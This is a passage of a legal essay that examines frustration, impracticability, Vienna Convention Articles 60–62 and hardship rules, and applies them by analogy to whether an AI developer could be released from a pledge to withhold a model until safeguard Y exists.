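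The remedy was even more unusual. Teitelbaum kept the contract in force and set a new price, because cancelling it would have left Essex without its supply and given ALCOA a windfall from selling its capacity at much higher market rates. Essex would pay either the original price or a price that gave ALCOA a profit of one cent a pound, whichever was higher, up to the ceiling in the original agreement. Wright had refused something similar in *Transatlantic*, where the carrier wanted to keep its contract price and make the government pay for the longer voyage.

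The figures in Teitelbaum's opinion also weaken the case for intervening when he did. ALCOA had earned about $24.8 million on the contract up to 1975 and lost about $12.3 million in the next three years, so by the end of 1978 it was still about $12.5 million ahead. Almost all of the hardship was in losses he predicted for later years.

The companies settled while an appeal was pending, so no higher court ruled on the decision, and few American courts have followed it. Zundel (1982), in *Equitable Reformation of Long-Term Contracts*, described it as a break with judges' traditional reluctance to alter contracts. Some scholars welcomed the break, but the Harvard contracts scholar John Dawson objected that judges have no training in redesigning failed business deals. Section 272 of the Restatement, which allows relief on such terms as justice requires, gives the decision some support. Courts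 in several civil-law countries have clearer powers to adapt a contract.

### Who was better placed to bear the risk

Wright and McManus both considered who could have insured against the loss. Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield had made that question the basis of a general theory in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977). They assumed that most parties would want each risk to fall on whoever can deal with it most cheaply, because that leaves more value for both to share. In their view, when a contract does not deal with a risk, a court should allocate it as the parties would have if they had bargained over it.

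A court applying the theory first asks whether the promisor could have prevented the event at reasonable cost. If so, the promisor should pay for failing to perform. If neither side could have prevented the event, the loss should fall on the better insurer. Which party that is depends on who could better estimate the event's likelihood and the damage it would do, and on who could more cheaply buy insurance or spread the loss across many transactions. The court should release the promisor only if the other side was better placed to bear the risk.

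Posner later became a judge and drew on these ideas in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co v Carbon County Coal Co* (1986). An electricity company had agreed to buy coal for twenty years at a price that could rise but not fall below a minimum. Cheaper electricity then became available elsewhere, and regulators pressed the company to buy it. Posner refused to release the company from the contract, reasoning that a fixed-price contract puts the risk of falling prices on the buyer and the risk of rising prices on the seller.

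The main criticism is that the theory often gives no clear answer, because one party may know more about how likely an event is while the other can absorb the loss more easily. In *Transatlantic*, the carrier knew more about shipping routes, but the United States government could spread $43,972 across far more cargoes than any shipping company. The theory has no agreed way of weighing those advantages, and courts seldom have the evidence to measure them. George Triantis, in *Contractual Allocations of Unknown Risks* (1992), objected to judicial reallocation more generally. He argued that parties can allocate the risk of an event they never imagined by allocating the risk of a broader category that includes it. A fixed price covers cost increases from unknown causes as well as known ones, so a court that excuses the seller may undo a choice the parties made.

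The insurance argument is therefore more useful for confirming a result than for reaching one. It is strongest when the same party is better able to prevent the loss, knows more about the risk and is better able to pay.

### Pandemic closures and tariffs

Many tenants who had to close their businesses because of Covid-19 argued in court that they should be excused from paying rent, and most lost. In *Gap v Ponte Gadea* (2021), a federal court in New York refused to release a clothing chain from the lease of its Manhattan shop. In *West Pueblo Partners v Stone Brewing* (2023), a California appeal court considered a clause that excused delays caused by government restrictions. The tenant, a brewer, admitted that it had enough money to pay. The court held that it owed the rent because the restrictions had reduced its income without preventing it from paying.

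A Massachusetts trial judge took a different view in *UMNV 205-207 Newbury v Caffé Nero Americas* (2021). Caffé Nero could use its premises only as a café, and the state banned indoor dining from March to June 2020. The judge held that the ban had temporarily frustrated the lease's purpose, and he excused the rent for those months while the lease stayed in force.

In *SVAP III Poway Crossings v Fitness International* (2023), by contrast, a California appeal court made a gym pay rent for the months when it could not open. The gym had kept the premises and had not tried to end the lease, and the court would not let it stay without paying. Temporary frustration is therefore an uncertain defence, even for a business that has lost all use of its premises.

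The sharp rise in American import tariffs in 2025 again raised the question of whether higher costs excuse performance. A tariff makes goods more expensive but does not forbid anyone to deliver them, so an importer will struggle to use the part of section 2-615 on government orders and must show impracticability instead. The Code's official comment treats ordinary market changes as "exactly the type of business risk" that fixed-price contracts cover, though a severe shortage caused by war or an embargo can qualify. A 25 per cent tariff would add less to costs than Atlas had to absorb. Even an importer facing the 145 per cent tariff that the United States briefly imposed on many Chinese goods in April 2025 would meet the objection that the increase was foreseeable, because the two countries had been raising tariffs against each other since 2018.

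*Hemlock Semiconductor v SolarWorld* (2017) is also discouraging for importers. A German company had promised to buy polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels, at fixed prices for years. The market price collapsed, and the company blamed Chinese subsidies. The appeal court rejected its defences of impracticability and frustration of purpose, and the company owed nearly $800 million, including interest. It had accepted the risk of a price change, and a foreign government's part in moving the market did not alter that.

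### The cost of safeguard Y multiplies

The developer in the example pledge budgeted $20 million for safeguard Y, which now costs $23 million, $60 million or $240 million, depending on the scenario. Comparing these figures with the cases requires assuming, for now, that the developer had a contractual duty to build Y.

At $23 million, the increase is 15 per cent, almost the same as in *Transatlantic*, and the claim would fail. At $60 million, the cost has tripled. That is above the 100 per cent mentioned in *Publicker*, but the judge there was describing earlier cases and did not promise relief to everyone above that figure. The developer would need an exceptional cause, such as an embargo on an essential component. It would probably lose if Y had proved harder to design than its engineers expected. At $240 million, Y costs twelve times its budget, the same multiple as the gravel in *Mineral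 Park*, and this is the only one of the three figures at which the cases give good support for relief.

Even then, the developer would have to show that an affordable Y was a basic assumption of the pledge. ALCOA and Essex had both studied the index on which their price depended, but the people who relied on the pledge could not have shared a budget estimate that the developer never published. The developer would also have to separate outside causes from its own choices, which Atlas could not do. If Y became more expensive because the developer made its model far more capable than planned, the developer would have caused much of the extra $220 million itself. Being short of money would not help the developer either. Wright thought the test should be whether the promise can reasonably be performed, and that a party should not escape because its abilities are below normal.

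Even if the claim succeeded, the release could be limited. Howard and his partners had to pay for the gravel within reach, so the developer might have to build whatever parts of Y it could afford. If a cheaper method appeared a year later, the duty to build the rest could revive under section 269.

But the pledge does not require the developer to build Y, so the developer can obey it without spending anything on Y. A higher price for Y may make the wait longer or permanent, but it does not make waiting impracticable. As the pledge is worded, none of the three figures would excuse deploying without Y. The developer could argue instead that its purpose was to deploy safely, and that a permanent wait defeats that purpose. Under section 265, it would have to show that this was its principal purpose in making the pledge, and that it had not accepted the risk that Y would be late or never arrive.

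The developer was also better placed to bear the risk. It chose Y as the condition, knew most about what Y would involve, and decided when to start work on it. It could keep a reserve or spread the cost across its other products, as Atlas did. The people the pledge protects could do none of this, and insurance would not undo the harm from a biological weapon.

The argument is weaker if Y depends on help that only a government can give, such as protection against theft by a foreign intelligence service. A government may then be better able to prevent the problem, but the public would be no better able to bear it. The developer would have a good reason to ask the government for help, and could withhold the model until the help arrived.

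## Fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention

International law also allows a party to leave a treaty when circumstances change, under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, has never released a state on this ground. Like AI developers, and unlike the builders and shipowners in the contract cases, states often cannot be compelled to appear in court and defend their reasons. The Convention therefore requires a state to follow a procedure before it acts.

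### Russia and the Black Sea clauses

Older writers called the rule *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing thus", and some of them treated it as an unwritten condition of every treaty. The danger was that any state that wanted to leave a treaty could declare that the condition had failed.

In October 1870 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the ban on keeping a war fleet or naval arsenals on the Black Sea. The Treaty of Paris had imposed the ban in 1856, after Russia lost the Crimean War. Russia's foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, chose to make the announcement while Prussia was defeating France, which had helped to impose the ban. He argued that others had already departed from the settlement, since Moldavia and Wallachia had united to form Romania and foreign warships had entered the Black Sea.

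Britain protested, and the powers met in London. In January 1871 they signed a declaration, with Russia among the signatories, calling it an essential principle of the law of nations that no power can free itself from a treaty, or change its terms, without the consent of the others. In March the powers agreed to lift the ban, as Russia wanted, but only after Russia had accepted that it had no right to lift it alone.

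The London Declaration, read literally, does not allow a state to leave a treaty without the other parties' consent. Later lawyers were less strict but still cautious. In 1932 France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, that changed circumstances had ended the customs-free zones around Geneva. The judges found that France had not proved the zones depended on the circumstances it cited, so they did not need to decide how far the rule went.

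The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention, thought in the 1960s that leaving the rule out would also be dangerous, because a state with no lawful way out of an outdated treaty might break it. The Commission kept the rule but avoided its Latin name, *rebus sic stantibus*, because it did not want to suggest that the parties had silently agreed to a condition. English judges had moved away from the implied condition of *Taylor v Caldwell* for a similar reason.

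### The wording of Article 62

Under Article 62 of the Convention, a fundamental change of circumstances "may not be invoked" as a ground for ending or leaving a treaty "unless" the article's conditions are met (FCDO, 1980). A state that wants release is therefore bound by default and has to prove that it falls within the exception.

The change must affect circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty, and the parties must not have foreseen it. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the test is what the parties actually foresaw, not what they could have foreseen. He reasons that if they foresaw a change and made no special rule for it, they can't have thought it fundamental. On this reading, Article 62 is more favorable to the party seeking release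 than English law, under which an event can count against that party merely because it was foreseeable.

The existence of the earlier circumstances must also have been "an essential basis of the consent of the parties". The plural "parties" means that both sides must have shared the assumption, as in *Krell v Henry* and *Canary Wharf*. A state therefore cannot rely on a hope or motive that only it held.

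Finally, the change must "radically" transform "the extent of obligations still to be performed". This resembles Lord Radcliffe's test in *Davis*, but it covers only what the parties still have to do. If a treaty requires ten annual payments and a state has made eight, a court would ask how the change affects the other two. On a strict reading of "extent", a party cannot rely on Article 62 if the change makes the treaty almost pointless for it but adds nothing to its duties.

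Article 61 separately covers impossibility, where an object that the treaty cannot work without has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If two states had made the ferry agreement and the river dried up, the case would fall most naturally under that article. At the conference that adopted the Convention, some delegates wanted Article 61 to cover a state that could not pay its debts because of serious financial difficulty, but the majority refused.

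Even if a change meets every condition, a party cannot use it to terminate or withdraw from a treaty that establishes a boundary, because reopening borders whenever circumstances change would risk war. A party also cannot use a change that results from its own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation that it owes to any other party to the treaty.

Article 62's bar on relying on one's own breach is narrower than the English rule on self-induced change. The owner of the *Super Servant Two* lost under the English rule because of a lawful choice. The wording of Article 62 does not exclude a state whose lawful choice brought about the change, though the state may find it hard to show that nobody foresaw the result.

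A party that could end the treaty on these grounds may suspend it instead. Under Article 72, the parties need not perform during the suspension, but the rest of their legal relationship stays intact. They must not do anything that would tend to obstruct a return to performance.

### Notice, objection and settlement

Under Articles 65 to 68, a state that believes it meets the conditions must still notify the other parties in writing, stating what it proposes to do and why. It must give them at least three months to object, although it may shorten this period in cases of special urgency. If no one objects, it can carry out the measure by sending the others a formal instrument. It may withdraw the notice or the instrument at any time before either takes effect.

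If another party objects, the states must seek a solution by peaceful means, such as negotiation, mediation, arbitration or a court. If they find none within twelve months of the objection, any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Each side appoints two conciliators, and the four choose a chair. This five-member commission has up to a year to report, but its findings on the facts and the law are not binding. The Convention gives the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction only over disputes about peremptory norms, which are rules that no treaty may override.

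A contested claim could thus take more than two years and still end without a binding ruling. That is a serious weakness, and the Convention does not settle what a state may do if conciliation fails. But the procedure prevents a state from declaring itself free of a treaty and acting on that declaration immediately. It also forces the state to commit to specific reasons while the other parties can still answer them. The Seoul pledge on AI also requires published reasons, but it gives the other signatories no period in which to object.

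Article 65 makes one exception to its notice requirement in favour of the state seeking release. If another party accuses that state of violating the treaty, the state can raise changed circumstances in its defence even if it never gave notice.

### Iceland's fishing limits

In 1961 Britain accepted that Iceland could reserve the waters within 12 miles of its coast for its own fishing boats. In return, Iceland agreed that if Britain disputed a later, wider claim, either country could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. A decade later, Iceland announced a 50-mile limit. Britain took the dispute to the Court, and Iceland refused to appear, arguing in letters that the 1961 agreement no longer bound it. West Germany brought a parallel case.

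Iceland had two main arguments. The first was that modern fishing fleets were exploiting the stocks around its coast far more heavily, which threatened an economy that depended on fish. The second was that Britain's recognition of Iceland's 12-mile limit, which Iceland had obtained by promising to go to court, had lost its value because many states now accepted such limits.

In its *Fisheries Jurisdiction* judgment of February 1973, the Court ruled only on whether it could hear the case. It accepted that Article 62 in many respects stated existing customary law, the rules that states follow as binding even without a treaty. But the change had to make performance essentially different from what Iceland had undertaken. The only obligation in question was to let the Court decide a dispute about a wider fishing limit, and better trawlers had not changed that obligation. The two countries had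 expected exactly this sort of dispute. Iceland had also already benefited from Britain's acceptance of the 12-mile limit and now had to meet its own obligation in return.

The judges compared the change with the particular promise Iceland wanted to escape, not with Iceland's situation as a whole. Overfishing might have been a good reason for a wider fishing limit, but it did not justify avoiding a court hearing about that limit.

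### The dams on the Danube

Hungary raised a much broader claim in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In a 1977 treaty, it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of locks on the Danube to produce electricity, control floods and improve navigation. Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia then began building its own scheme, Variant C, to divert the river on Czechoslovak territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later.

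Hungary based its argument on the combined effect of several changes. The two countries had signed the treaty as socialist neighbours with planned economies, and both had since moved to a market economy. The project also looked less profitable, scientists knew more about the damage it might do, and international environmental law had developed.

In paragraph 104 of the judgment, the Court considered Hungary's arguments in turn. It agreed that political conditions had been relevant to the treaty in 1977, but they were not so closely linked to its aims, which concerned energy, floods and shipping, that they formed an essential basis of consent. The same was true of the economic system. The project might well have become less profitable, but the evidence did not show a fall large enough to transform the two countries' obligations radically, so Hungary's position was close to that of the builders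 in *Davis*.

The judges rejected the environmental argument because they did not think that new knowledge and new law had been "completely unforeseen". They pointed to three articles of the treaty that required Hungary and Czechoslovakia to protect water quality, nature and fishing. The two states could have used these articles to adapt the project. A clause that lets the parties respond to new knowledge is therefore evidence that they expected such knowledge, which makes a plea of changed circumstances harder to sustain.

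The phrase "completely unforeseen" is in slight tension with Kolb's view that only actual foresight counts, because it suggests that a change counts as foreseen if the parties expected change of a general kind. But the Court inferred that expectation from the treaty's text, not from what a sensible negotiator should have guessed, so its view is close to Kolb's.

The Court rejected Hungary's plea even when it considered all the changes together. It held that the stability of treaties requires such a plea to succeed "only in exceptional cases", and cited the negative wording of Article 62 in support. It also criticised the way Hungary had left, because six days' notice allowed no real time for consultation. The Convention did not apply directly, since both states had ratified it after 1977, but they agreed that its procedural articles broadly reflected customary law and rested on a duty of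 good faith.

Hungary had also pleaded necessity, meaning that it had to act to avert a grave and imminent danger. The Court held that necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty but cannot end the treaty. The treaty is dormant while the danger lasts, and the duty to perform it resumes afterwards. Necessity is a more useful comparison than Article 62 for a developer with a temporary difficulty.

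### The wine importer and the lenient judges

The doctrine came closest to succeeding in another court. The European Community had an agreement with Yugoslavia that reduced customs duties on Yugoslav wine. Yugoslavia fell into civil war in 1991, and that November the Community's Council suspended the concessions with immediate effect, although the agreement provided for termination on six months' notice. Racke, a German company that imported Yugoslav wine, received a bill for the full duty and argued that the suspension violated international law.

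In *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1998), the European Court of Justice accepted that Racke could rely on the customary rule about changed circumstances. But because the rule was complex and some of its concepts were imprecise, the court asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error in applying it, and found that it had not. The court reasoned that the agreement with Yugoslavia depended on the country being at peace and having institutions able to carry out the agreement throughout its territory. It also saw no point in granting preferences to stimulate trade with a state that was breaking up.

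The Community had not followed Article 65 either. It had warned in October that it would act if the fighting continued, and the judges held that the article's detailed requirements were not part of customary law. The International Court of Justice had been less forgiving of Hungary's six days' notice.

The lenient standard probably decided the case. Judges applying the conditions themselves might have asked how an obligation to charge lower customs duties had become any greater in extent. The Community's real complaint was that the agreement had lost its purpose, which is closer to the hirer's argument in *Krell* than to the wording of Article 62. A party that only has to avoid manifest error can win with reasons that a judge deciding the question afresh would reject.

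Kolb writes that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention took effect in 1980. *Racke* is consistent with that claim only because the judges reviewed the Council's assessment of whether circumstances had fundamentally changed and did not make their own.

### Ukraine and the ban on landmines

The most important recent use of Article 62 concerns the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Ukraine joined in 2006, but Russia never has. By 2025, Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for three years and wanted to use mines itself.

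Withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty takes effect six months after notice, but a state at war remains bound until the war ends, so Ukraine could not simply leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also feared Russia but were at peace, so they could withdraw lawfully. Poland's withdrawal was the last of the five to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

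In July 2025, Ukraine's parliament voted, with 299 deputies in favour, to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty until Russia's aggression had completely stopped (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). The law stated that Ukraine was "guided by" Article 62 (Human Rights Watch, *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). The government notified the other parties through the UN Secretary-General.

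The foreign ministry had already given the government's reasons, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). The ministry said that Russia had used mines extensively since 2014 and that its mass use of them since 2022 had given it an "asymmetric advantage". It argued that these circumstances did not exist when Ukraine ratified the treaty and that no one could have foreseen them. As a result, in its view, the treaty unjustly restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself under the UN Charter.

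Several states objected formally, including Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia. In December 2025 the parties to the treaty met in Geneva and adopted a report stating that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the meeting confirmed Ukraine was still bound and called on it to keep working within the treaty. Some governments wanted the report to go further. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, recorded its concern that the text left out points most speakers had made, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official summary.

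The treaty's wording is the main obstacle for Ukraine, because members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Armies use mines in war, so a ban that lapsed in wartime would achieve little. Kolb considers the argument that a state which may withdraw from a treaty may also take the milder step of suspending it. But suspension would then have to meet the conditions for withdrawal, so it could not take effect until the war was over.

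Ukraine therefore has to rely on Article 62 itself. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that the article does not apply to armed conflict, and Human Rights Watch cites Article 73 for the same purpose. Under Article 73, the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities. This weakens Ukraine's case but does not settle it, because Article 73 leaves open whether Article 62 applies to armed conflict.

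Kolb is more willing to consider the claim, since Ukraine may have consented on the understanding that it would not be at a disadvantage against an enemy outside the treaty that was willing to use mines, and perhaps no one foresaw the war. He also observes that the depositary, the UN official who handles the treaty's formalities, did not address the argument from Article 62. He still finds it quite uncertain whether the article applies. He concludes that a state cannot in any case suspend a treaty immediately on its own, because Article 65 and customary law give the other parties a role in the process.

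Ukraine's claim is sympathetic but seems weak under Article 62's conditions. Russia was not a party to the treaty when Ukraine joined, and the ban made no exception for wars against non-parties, so it is unlikely that all the parties took Russia's restraint for granted. The duty not to use mines is also unchanged. Honouring it now means losing far more lives and money, but the test under Article 62 is whether the extent of the obligation has changed.

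Ukraine has not changed its position. In April 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Heorhii Tykhyi said the decision was about protecting people now, not about reciprocity, according to LB.ua's *МЗС пояснило відмову від зобовязань України за Оттавською конвенцією* (2026). He added that regional security had changed so fundamentally that the Baltic states, Poland and Finland had taken similar steps. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because those countries used the treaty's own withdrawal procedure.

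By November, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported that Ukraine had acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including some that drones can deliver. The organisation considers this a violation because, in its view, Ukraine is still fully bound. The objections have not stopped Ukraine, and no court has ruled on its claim. But the other parties could judge its reasons against a treaty text, and they reached a collective answer within five months.

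### The Energy Charter Treaty

Some lawyers have tried to use Article 62 against the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which lets foreign investors in energy, including fossil fuels, bring claims against governments. Several European states have left the treaty because they feared claims over their climate policies, but a sunset clause protects existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. If climate change counted as a fundamental change of circumstances, a state might avoid the sunset clause. *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a paper from the treaty's secretariat, discusses this idea and stresses that a state may invoke Article 62 only in exceptional circumstances.

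The idea faces the difficulty that defeated Hungary, because governments knew about climate change in 1994 and the treaty's preamble refers to the 1992 UN climate convention. Supporters can reply that no one expected the scale of the problem or how quickly countries would have to give up fossil fuels. But the Danube judgment suggests that having foreseen the general development is enough to defeat the argument.

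### A co-signatory defects

Suppose five developers make the example pledge together. One of them, Developer E, then deploys a model above threshold X without safeguard Y and offers no justification. Developer A has kept the pledge and now wants to deploy as well. Companies can't make treaties, so the Vienna Convention applies only by analogy, but it deals with this problem more fully than contract law does.

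Developer A might claim that circumstances have changed, since it made the pledge when all five were holding back. Under Article 62 it would have to show that nobody foresaw a defection. That would be difficult, because people ask for binding promises when they fear that someone may not cooperate without them.

Article 60, on material breach, fits the facts better. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Developer E has violated the pledge's only substantive provision. Developer A does not have to prove that the violation was unforeseen, or that E's compliance was an essential basis of its own consent. It relies on another party's breach, which is easier to prove than a fundamental change of circumstances.

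Article 60 also limits how the others may respond. The four remaining developers could suspend or end the pledge by unanimous agreement, either between themselves and E or for everyone. If they cannot agree, A has two possible routes.

As a party specially affected by the breach, A could suspend the pledge, but only in its relations with E. This works for treaties that exchange benefits, as when one state closes its airports to another state's airlines. It is of little use to A, because a deployed model reaches the public and A would still be bound by its promise to the other three parties.

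Article 60 also allows any innocent party to suspend a treaty for itself if one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance. The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind, since a state that disarms while a neighbour secretly rearms is in danger. Whether the pledge is of this kind depends on why the five made it. If they wanted to ensure that no model of their own would help anyone make a biological weapon, E's breach does not affect A's ability to do its part. If each could wait only because the others were waiting, A has a good case for suspending the pledge. Their joint promise is some evidence of this, but companies may also sign together for publicity. A's case would be stronger if the text described their restraint as mutual.

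Even that argument could fail, because Article 60's rules on breach do not apply to provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. Without this exception, a state could answer another's wrong by harming civilians who had no part in it. Kolb thinks the exception would probably have prevented Ukraine from relying on Russia's use of mines even if Russia had been a party to the treaty. The people whom safeguard Y protects are in a similar position to those civilians, because they did not deploy E's model and a second unprotected model would add to their danger. The pledge has features of both a disarmament treaty and a humanitarian one, so the comparison leaves A's right to suspend in real doubt.

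The right to terminate for breach also depends on when a party acts and whether it has kept the treaty itself. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim of breach because Hungary ended the treaty in May 1992, and Czechoslovakia did not break it until it diverted the river in October. Building the diversion works was not yet a breach. Likewise, Developer A would be acting too soon if E had only trained its model or begun preparing a launch, unless E had openly renounced the pledge. The Court added that Hungary's own earlier breach had brought about Czechoslovakia's, and that this alone would have prejudiced Hungary's right to terminate. A must therefore have kept the pledge itself. The Court also refused to treat the two states' breaches as the end of their treaty, so the pledge would not end automatically if several of the five broke it.

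Developer A would then have to give notice, explain its reasons and normally wait three months, since Article 65 covers breach as well as changed circumstances. Under Article 45, a state that learns of a breach but carries on as if the treaty were still in force may lose the right to invoke that breach, so A should not delay too long. If A did suspend its pledge, it would have to avoid obstructing a return to it. It could perhaps offer its model through an online service that it can shut down, but it could not publish the model for anyone to copy, because it could not recall the copies if the pledge resumed.

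The answer is different if the company that deploys without Y never made the pledge. Developer F may be as reckless as E and may take as many customers from A, but it has broken no promise. Ukraine faced the same obstacle because, as Kolb explains, Russia's use of mines could not be a material breach of a treaty that Russia had never joined.

Developer A would then have only Article 62 to rely on, and that argument would probably fail. The five knew when they made the pledge that other companies had not joined. They could hardly claim that an outsider's restraint was an essential basis of their consent if they never obtained a promise of it. F's deployment also does not increase A's obligation, which is still to wait. If the five wanted to be free to deploy whenever an outsider did, they needed to write an exit clause.

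## Hardship rules: adjusting an obligation instead of ending it

A developer that revises its safety framework usually wants to change an obligation, for example by setting a later deadline or using another safeguard, rather than drop the framework altogether. Neither frustration nor Article 62 allows for such a change, and few American courts have followed the judge who set a new price in *ALCOA v Essex*. Hardship rules do allow for it, usually by sending the parties back to negotiate before a court changes anything.

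### The UNIDROIT conditions

The most detailed hardship rules are in *Chapter 6* of the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a model code that parties can choose for their contract and that courts and arbitrators sometimes consult. UNIDROIT is an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works to harmonise private law.

A party must normally perform its contract even at a heavy loss. A carrier that has promised monthly shipments at a fixed rate, for example, cannot demand 5 per cent more because fuel has become expensive. Under Article 6.2.2, hardship exists only if events fundamentally alter the balance of the contract, either by raising the cost of what one party must do or by reducing the value of what it receives. The party claiming hardship must also meet four conditions.

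- The events happened, or became known to it, after it made the contract.
- It could not reasonably have taken them into account at that time.
- They were beyond its control.
- It had not assumed the risk of them.

In the official commentary's examples, an oil supplier that fixes its price for five years despite acute political tension in the region gets no relief when a war drives prices up, because the rise was foreseeable. An insurer that covers ships against war cannot charge more when war breaks out in three countries at once. However, a waste company halfway through a four-year contract can claim hardship if the government sets storage prices ten times higher, but only for the remaining two years.

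The Principles also deal with gradual change, which troubled Lord Reid in *Davis*. A trend that began before the contract does not count as hardship unless it speeds up dramatically. In the commentary's example, a currency that was already falling slowly loses about 80 per cent of its value in a political crisis a month after the sale, which normally amounts to hardship.

### Asking for new terms while keeping the old ones

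Under Article 6.2.3, the disadvantaged party can ask the other side to renegotiate. It must do so without undue delay and give its reasons. It must honestly believe that hardship exists and not make the request as a tactic. Both sides must then negotiate constructively and share the information the other needs, but neither has to reach an agreement.

A party may not stop performing just because it has asked for new terms. UNIDROIT's reasons for this rule are that hardship is exceptional and that parties might abuse a right to stop. Without the rule, a party could escape a burdensome duty for months by sending a letter. The commentary allows exceptions in extraordinary circumstances. For example, if new safety rules require extra equipment in a factory, the builder may withhold that equipment until the parties agree on a price.

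Under this rule, the developer in the example must withhold its model while it argues for a revision of the pledge. If it announces that the pledge no longer fits the circumstances and deploys the model the same day, it has broken the rule even if the revision is justified.

If the talks fail within a reasonable time, either party can go to court. A court that finds hardship may end the contract on terms it sets or adapt it to restore the balance, but only if this is reasonable. It may also order more talks or leave the terms alone. In an example from the commentary, an importer agrees to buy beer for three years, and its country then bans alcohol. If the importer can resell the beer in a neighbouring country for less, the court may lower the price. If it cannot, the court may end the contract but make the importer pay for the last consignment, already on its way. An adapted price need not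 cover the whole loss, because the court also considers the risks each side took.

### The French and German rules

French law long barred courts from adapting private contracts. The owner of the Canal de Craponne maintained it in return for charges that neighbouring landowners had agreed to in 1560 and 1567. By the nineteenth century the charges were worth almost nothing, and the lower courts raised them. In 1876 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, reversed that decision. Lutzi, in *Introducing Imprévision into French Contract Law*, contrasts this with the French administrative courts, which have allowed temporary surcharges so that public services could continue.

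*Hardship Under French Law* (Tetley 2016) called the reform of France's civil rule, which took effect on 1 October 2016, a "radical departure". Under Article 1195, as translated in the French Ministry of Justice's *The Law of Contract*, a party may ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change makes performance "excessively onerous" and it had not accepted that risk. It must continue to perform in the meantime. If the other side refuses or the talks fail, the two can agree to end the contract or jointly ask a court to adapt it. If they cannot agree within a reasonable time, either can ask the court to revise the contract or end it.

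*The paradoxes of the theory of imprévision in the new French law of contract* points out that a right to request talks is odd when the other side has a right to refuse them. The pressure to negotiate comes from the possibility that a judge will impose terms neither side likes.

The drafters of the German Civil Code deliberately left out a general rule on changed circumstances, but hyperinflation after the First World War made many contracts ruinous. In 1922 Germany's highest court adopted the doctrine that a contract may lose its basis, and the legislature wrote it into section 313 of the Code only in 2002. Lutzi describes a test with three parts: circumstances have changed, the parties would not have made the same contract if they had known, and it would be unfair to refuse any amendment. The disadvantaged party can then demand the terms that both would have agreed to had they been aware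 of the risk, and can end the contract only if adaptation fails.

Article 1195 is mainly about expense, while the German rule covers any shared assumption basic to the contract. German courts have applied it in cases about a building permit for a prefabricated house and a footballer's transfer after a match-fixing scandal. The German rule is therefore the better model for a developer who objects that a term no longer makes sense, rather than that it costs too much.

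### Steel at 70 per cent more

A dispute over scaffolding tubes shows how a duty to renegotiate works. Scafom, a Dutch company, had ordered the tubes from the French predecessor of Lorraine Tubes. The price of steel rose unforeseeably by 70 per cent, and the contracts had no price-adjustment clause. In March 2004 the seller asked for an average increase of 47.99 per cent and threatened to cancel the orders if Scafom refused. Scafom rejected any increase and made no counter-offer.

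Scafom then went to court for an interim order. On 27 April a judge ordered the seller to deliver at the agreed price and half of the disputed increase to be placed on deposit. The seller finished the deliveries by October. An appeal court in Antwerp later decided that Scafom had breached its duty of good faith by refusing to renegotiate. The judges could not know what price the talks would have produced, so they set a fair sum of €450,000.

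In *Scafom International BV v. Lorraine Tubes S.A.S* (2009), the Belgian Supreme Court upheld the Antwerp court's result. The Antwerp court had relied on pre-reform French law, but the Supreme Court relied on the UN convention on international sales and used the UNIDROIT Principles to fill a gap in it.

That reasoning is controversial. Veneziano (2010), in *UNIDROIT Principles and CISG*, doubted that a general appeal to the principles of international trade could justify importing the hardship rules. Several arbitrators had found those rules too innovative to count as current practice. She thought a narrower right to renegotiate could be based on good faith.

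The interim order is a useful model because it kept the tube deliveries going and gave the seller some protection while the dispute continued. But the Antwerp court also held that the seller had done nothing wrong by refusing to deliver without a price change, which is hard to square with UNIDROIT's rule on continued performance. The case therefore gives clearer support for a duty to negotiate than for a duty to perform during the negotiations.

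### Change and mistake

In the ferry example, a new dam that dries out the river is a changed circumstance. If a hidden rock had always blocked the only landing place and neither side knew, the agreement would rest on a mistake. The difference matters when a developer says it has learned something since it made its promise, because what it learned may have been true all along.

Hardship rules largely make no distinction between circumstances that change after signing and assumptions that were already false. Section 313(2) treats a basic assumption that proves false like a later change. German courts have accepted soil conditions as the basis of a construction contract, although those conditions existed before signing. UNIDROIT's condition that events happened "or became known" later can also cover an existing fact that a party discovers after signing, if the party could not reasonably have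 allowed for it.

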